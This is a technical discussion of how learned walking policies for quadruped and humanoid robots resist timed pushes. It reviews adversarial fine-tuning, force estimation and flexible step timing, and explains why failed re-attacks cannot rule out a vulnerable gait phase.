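A graph of survival against push size would then show how the toppling thresholds are spread over the gait cycle. If timing made no difference, survival would drop from 100 percent to zero at a single push size. The more the threshold varies with phase, the more gradual the drop. The median threshold is the size at which half of the pushes cause a fall. The worst case is the smallest size that causes any falls, and finding it takes the most trials.

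For leftward kicks, the learned controller of Banuş and colleagues survived every trial at 2.0 m/s and half of them at 4.19 m/s. Differences in kick timing could explain this gradual decline, but so could differences in the robot's starting posture, speed and sensor noise, which they also varied. Sorting the trials by phase would help separate these explanations, and it would need no new experiments because the test program set the phase of every kick. Splitting each policy's 6,000 trials by six directions and ten parts of the gait cycle would leave about 100 per combination, or about ten at each kick size.

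## Training against timed disturbances

Random pushes seldom hit a policy's weak spots during training. *Adversarial fine-tuning* adds attacks from a learned adversary, which hits those spots repeatedly. Designers take a finished walking policy, let the adversary disturb some of the simulated robots, and continue training with the same reward.

### How a small share of attacks changes the policy

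Shi and colleagues start fine-tuning from the policy's saved weights, so the robot doesn't have to learn to walk again. When they fine-tuned the DARPA policy, a simulated robot had a 5 percent chance of being exposed to the adversary and otherwise got the usual random disturbances. The adversary reacts to the robot's state at every step, so its attack, unlike a recorded sequence of forces, adjusts as the policy changes.

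Exposing just 5 percent of the robots to an adversary would make preventing falls matter much more in training. In the earlier estimate, a weakness triggered by one random kick in 1,000 lowered the training objective by only 0.04 percent. If the adversary toppled its 5 percent after 1.38 seconds, the time the slowed adversary took against the simple policy, each of those robots would lose half of the reward it would have earned by walking on, given a discount of 0.99 and 50 steps a second. The falls would therefore lower the objective by 2.5 percent, about 60 times as much as before. A wider gait that reduces the reward by 0.1 percent would then improve the objective if it prevented those falls.

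By the same arithmetic, too many attacks make a policy overcautious. If half of the robots met the adversary, falls would reduce the objective by 25 percent. A cautious gait that earned 10 percent less reward at every step would then score higher overall, and the robot would walk that way even when undisturbed.

### New attacks on the fine-tuned ANYmal

The old adversary is a poor test of a fine-tuned policy because the policy was trained against it. A fairer test is a *re-attack*, in which the researchers freeze the policy again and train a new adversary against it.

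The attack on the original DARPA policy needed orientation errors of 2 to 3 degrees. After fine-tuning, newly trained adversaries failed even with errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The physical robot also kept its balance when an operator added further disturbances during the attack.

Shi and colleagues also tested both versions on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The original policy quickly lost its balance, while the fine-tuned one reacted in time. Because the adversary had not simulated either surface, this result suggests that the fine-tuned policy learned more than how to resist one attack, although the researchers don't report how many trials they ran.

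The gain cost little in ordinary walking. The table gives the changes after fine-tuning.

| Terrain | Average joint torque | Average error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | +0.42 N·m | +0.002 m/s |
| Rough ground | −1.76 N·m | −0.006 m/s |
| Stairs | +0.26 N·m | +0.008 m/s |
| Random stones | −0.26 N·m | +0.006 m/s |

An overcautious policy would probably follow its commanded speed worse or strain its motors more, and there is little sign of either.

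In a less prominent experiment that is more relevant to small pushes, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the policy that had trained with random forces of up to 100 N, then trained a new adversary that could only push. This adversary needed a higher force limit to topple the fine-tuned robot than the earlier adversary had needed, especially on uneven ground. It still succeeded once the limit was high enough, but enough force will topple any robot. The timing of the pushes is unknown, so any vulnerable window in the gait cycle may have narrowed, moved to another phase, or stayed where it was and required more force.

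### Left, then right

Fine-tuning fixes the weakness that the adversary found but can leave others. In the first attack on the simple policy, the adversary could push to only one side. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on that attack and trained a new adversary that could push to both sides. The new adversary toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing to the side that the first adversary could not.

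The researchers then ran two rounds of adversarial attack and fine-tuning on the policy that had trained only with pushes near the forward-backward line. The first adversary pushed the robot to the left. Fine-tuning improved its resistance to leftward pushes, but it stayed weak against rightward ones. A second adversary found that weakness, and a second round of fine-tuning reduced it. After each round, the researchers measured the smallest steady force that made the robot fall. By the end, it resisted pushes from both sides better than at the start.

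In this case the researchers had introduced the weakness deliberately and knew to check both sides. A weak gait phase is harder to anticipate. For example, a policy might fall after a push of 14 N·s at one phase and 16 N·s at another. If the adversary finds the first and fine-tuning raises the threshold there to 20 N·s, the policy improves by 6 N·s at that phase, but its worst-case robustness rises by only 2 N·s. Fine-tuning also changes how the robot walks, so it could create a new weak phase. Attacking the policy again can reveal either problem, provided that the new adversary can target a different phase and direction.

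### Alternating training on a humanoid

Zhang and colleagues alternate 100 updates of the adversary with 100 updates of the policy throughout training. Under their selective attack, the resulting G1 policies finished 95.7 percent of trials without falling, while policies trained with random disturbances finished none. In the easier test, with random disturbances, the adversarially trained policies finished 97.4 percent of trials and the randomly trained ones 94.4 percent.

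Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the adversary in the test was new. If the policies had trained against the same one, 95.7 percent is probably too favourable, because they had already practised against its typical attacks. The test also allowed only small attacks, which could change motor torques and stiffness by at most 5 percent and joint readings by at most 0.015 radians (less than 1 degree). The adversary did not push the robot or target specific gait phases, so a well-timed push could still topple a robot running these policies.

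Tests on the physical robot provide better evidence that the training helps in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues describe five groups of ten trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate rose from 65 to 90 percent, a gain of about 25 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 40 percent is the relative improvement. Half of the reported percentages are odd numbers, but fifty pass-or-fail trials can only give even ones, so the scoring or the number of trials must have differed from the description. Such an error is unlikely to account for the gains of 36 and 37 points on slopes and stairs, where the adversarially trained robot tripped and slipped less. It also coped better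 with thin ridges that its terrain map tended to miss.

The most useful result for designing such training is that a selective adversary harms undisturbed walking less than one that attacks at every time step. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against each type of adversary at four strengths of disturbance, then let the robots walk undisturbed. Performance dropped as the training attacks got stronger, and it dropped faster for the policies trained under constant attack. Those policies also lost more performance than policies trained with random disturbances.

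A policy under constant attack never trains on normal walking. The selective adversary leaves most time steps undisturbed, so the policy learns to recover without losing its usual gait. Shi and colleagues instead leave most of the robots undisturbed. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same policy, and their results could differ for timed pushes because only the selective adversary has to choose when to attack.

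### A limit on the damage per newton

Training against an adversary can also fail outright. Long and colleagues trained a quadruped with their disturber and a constraint that keeps the performance lost to each disturbance in proportion to its force. The constraint loosens when the robot is moving toward a better state and tightens when it is moving toward a worse one. They compared the full method with three versions that lacked the disturber, the constraint or both. The versions without the disturber used random forces that rose gradually to 100 N.

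The version with a disturber but no constraint failed immediately under ordinary random forces on every terrain, apparently because without the constraint, the disturber made training too unstable for the robot to learn reliable walking. The constraint alone was not enough either, since all three reduced versions failed at the first attack by a newly trained disturber. The full method withstood many attacks, especially on slopes and uneven blocks.

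This test attacks the trained policies again with outside forces, so it is closer to the subject than the G1 test. But the new disturbers trained for only 500 rounds, a tenth as long as the policies, and had the same short-term objective as the disturber used in training. An adversary rewarded for causing falls might succeed where these failed. Long and colleagues graph walking speed but do not report fall rates or when in the gait cycle the pushes occurred.

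They also trained a quadruped to walk on its hind legs while applying forces of up to 50 N, then pushed it with 100 to 150 N for 0.2 seconds, an impulse of 20 to 30 N·s. Over 32 runs for each push direction, it fell much less often than one trained with random forces. The pushes came every 5 seconds regardless of the robot's posture, so this test measures average performance under strong pushes.

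### Stronger random pushes

Training with stronger random pushes instead of using an adversary can increase a robot's general resistance but still leave it vulnerable at its weakest moments. Training for legged robots commonly uses random forces of up to 30 N. Long and colleagues gradually raised the limit to 100 N, but the resulting policy performed worse than the one trained against the disturber. Its training forces were as strong as any the disturber could use, so a lack of strong pushes does not explain why it failed the re-attack. In tests by Shi and colleagues, similar training did make a robot harder to topple.

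### Estimating the push

Most walking policies have to infer a push from its effects on the body. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, calculate the disturbance and give it to the policy as an input. Their method compares the robot's measured momentum with the momentum that its motors and gravity should have produced. Any difference must come from outside forces or from errors in the model of the robot. If $\tau$ is the true disturbance and $\hat{\tau}$ the estimate, the estimate follows

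$$\dot{\hat{\tau}} = K(\tau - \hat{\tau})$$

where the gain $K$ sets how fast it catches up. With a gain of 20 per second, for example, the estimate of a steady push reaches 63 percent of the true value after 0.05 seconds and 86 percent after 0.1. A sudden kick of 20 N·s would show up as a force of 400 N that fades at the same rate. A higher gain responds faster but amplifies sensor noise, so Lyu and colleagues also smooth the result, which adds some delay. The policy receives 35 numbers, six for the robot's base and one for each of its 29 joints. The method also needs the base's speed, which they get from a laser scanner on the torso.

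In the pendulum example, faster detection helps only against late pushes. Suppose it lets the foot start moving after a delay of 0.02 seconds instead of 0.05. With 0.10 seconds left before touchdown, the largest push the robot can cancel in one step rises from 0.24 to 0.38 m/s. With 0.05 seconds left, it rises from zero to 0.17 m/s. With 0.20 seconds or more left, it does not change, because the foot has time to use its full reach even with the longer delay.

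Late pushes may also be the hardest to recognise. The estimate of external force includes the force of the ground on the feet, which changes abruptly at touchdown. The policy has to learn to distinguish the effect of a push from that of a normal footstep.

Lyu and colleagues report that their policy, tested on a G1, was more robust than one without the force estimate under disturbances to the torso, pushes while standing, and unequal loads in the hands. The policy shifted its posture to compensate for the unequal loads, although it had never trained with them. These tests support the idea that knowing the force helps. However, they do not use a learned adversary, and a standing robot has no gait phase, so the effect on a vulnerable window is still a prediction from the pendulum model.

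### Letting the foot land elsewhere, or sooner

Another remedy is to reward the policy for recovering the way the capture-point formula suggests. *HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a G1 a bonus for keeping its capture point within the area that its feet support. Further bonuses encourage it to resist a disturbance first with its ankles, then with its hips, and finally by moving its swing foot toward the capture point. Adding these rewards raised the average error in sideways speed from 0.14 to 0.18 m/s and left the forward error at 0.07 m/s. The space the robot could reliably reach with its hands grew from 0.27 to 0.31 cubic metres. The rewards therefore did little harm to everyday performance, but these figures do not measure how well the robot resists a push.

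Step timing may matter more than foot placement. In the pendulum example, shortening the steps after a push removed the vulnerable window at 20 N·s. In the next table, the robot may also end the current step early. All steps last at least 0.2 seconds, the foot has the same speed and reach as before, and the robot may take any number of steps to recover.

| Time left before planned touchdown | All steps 0.4 s | Later steps 0.2 s | Current step may also end early |
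|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | 0.36 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 1.06 m/s |
| 0.20 s | 0.70 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 1.06 m/s |
| 0.10 s | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.05 s | 0.31 m/s | 0.90 m/s | 0.90 m/s |

With fixed steps, the robot can survive a push more than twice as strong at its best moment as at its worst. With flexible steps, the difference is only 18 percent, and the robot can survive a stronger push at its worst moment than it could at its best with fixed steps. Flexible timing therefore removes most of the advantage of choosing when to push. A real robot would gain less from flexible timing, because swinging a heavy leg that fast disturbs the body and requires strong motors.

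Tests on Cassie also support adjusting step timing. The controller that recalculated its step durations withstood larger forces than older controllers when pushed at four set gait phases. Step timing is the only remedy here that has been tested at controlled phases, but the experimenters chose the pushes in advance instead of using a learned adversary, and the controller was built from equations. The closest result for learned policies comes from Banuş and colleagues, whose quadruped could withstand only weaker upward kicks when it could not adjust its pace. That result is an average over all phases.

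Impulse limits from different step-timing studies are comparable only if the robots have the same mass and the pushes have the same direction and phase. A fair comparison would test the same robot with the same pushes at the same phases, once with fixed step times and once with flexible ones.

Some training methods discourage robots from changing the timing of their steps. Yang and colleagues train the walking part of their controller with a gait clock and reward each foot for being on the ground during its scheduled 60 percent of the cycle. A robot that puts a foot down early to catch itself loses some of that reward. The loss may be too small to prevent the step when the robot would otherwise fall, but designers could avoid the conflict by suspending this reward after a push.

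### Why failed attacks cannot rule out a window

A failed re-attack may only mean that the new adversary missed a weakness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to cover every weakness.

Repeating the attack helps if the runs are independent. If each new adversary has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain weakness, five will all miss it about 17 percent of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3 percent of the time. But nobody knows the real chance, and adversaries with the same design miss the same weaknesses. If a penalty keeps the force from changing quickly enough to hit a narrow window in the gait cycle, no number of runs will find a weakness there.

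Testing a grid of single pushes avoids this problem but leaves gaps between the tested phases. Suppose tests at 20 evenly spaced phases find no toppling threshold below 18 N·s. Every phase is then within 2.5 percent of the gait cycle of a tested one, so if the threshold changes by at most 1 N·s per percent, it can't drop below 15.5 N·s anywhere. But the tests don't establish that limit on the rate of change, and the limit is least plausible around touchdown, where the robot's support changes within milliseconds.

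There are too many possible sequences of pushes to test them all. Seven pushes with 16 possible directions each, starting at any of 20 phases, give about 5.4 billion combinations. A simulator that runs 1,024 robots at once would need more than five million batches to cover them, and that is for only one walking speed, one floor and one push strength.

A mathematical proof could cover cases that nobody has tested, and Long and colleagues do prove a theorem about their constraint. Let $C(s)$ be the cost in state $s$, $d(s)$ the force, and $V(s)$ a bounded estimate of future cost. The theorem requires that

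$$C(s) - \eta\,\lVert d(s) \rVert < V(s) - \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

in every state that the robot reaches, where $s'$ is the next state. Adding this up over a long walk cancels all the $V$ terms except the first and the last, and their share of the average shrinks to zero. The average cost can then be at most $\eta$ times the average force.

The theorem holds only if the inequality does, and training enforces the inequality only on average over the states it samples. A new adversary may drive the robot into states that training never sampled. The theorem also limits only the average penalty for poor walking, and a robot can fall once without raising that average much. A proof that rules out a vulnerable window would have to show that the robot stays upright after every push within the budget, from every state it can reach while walking.
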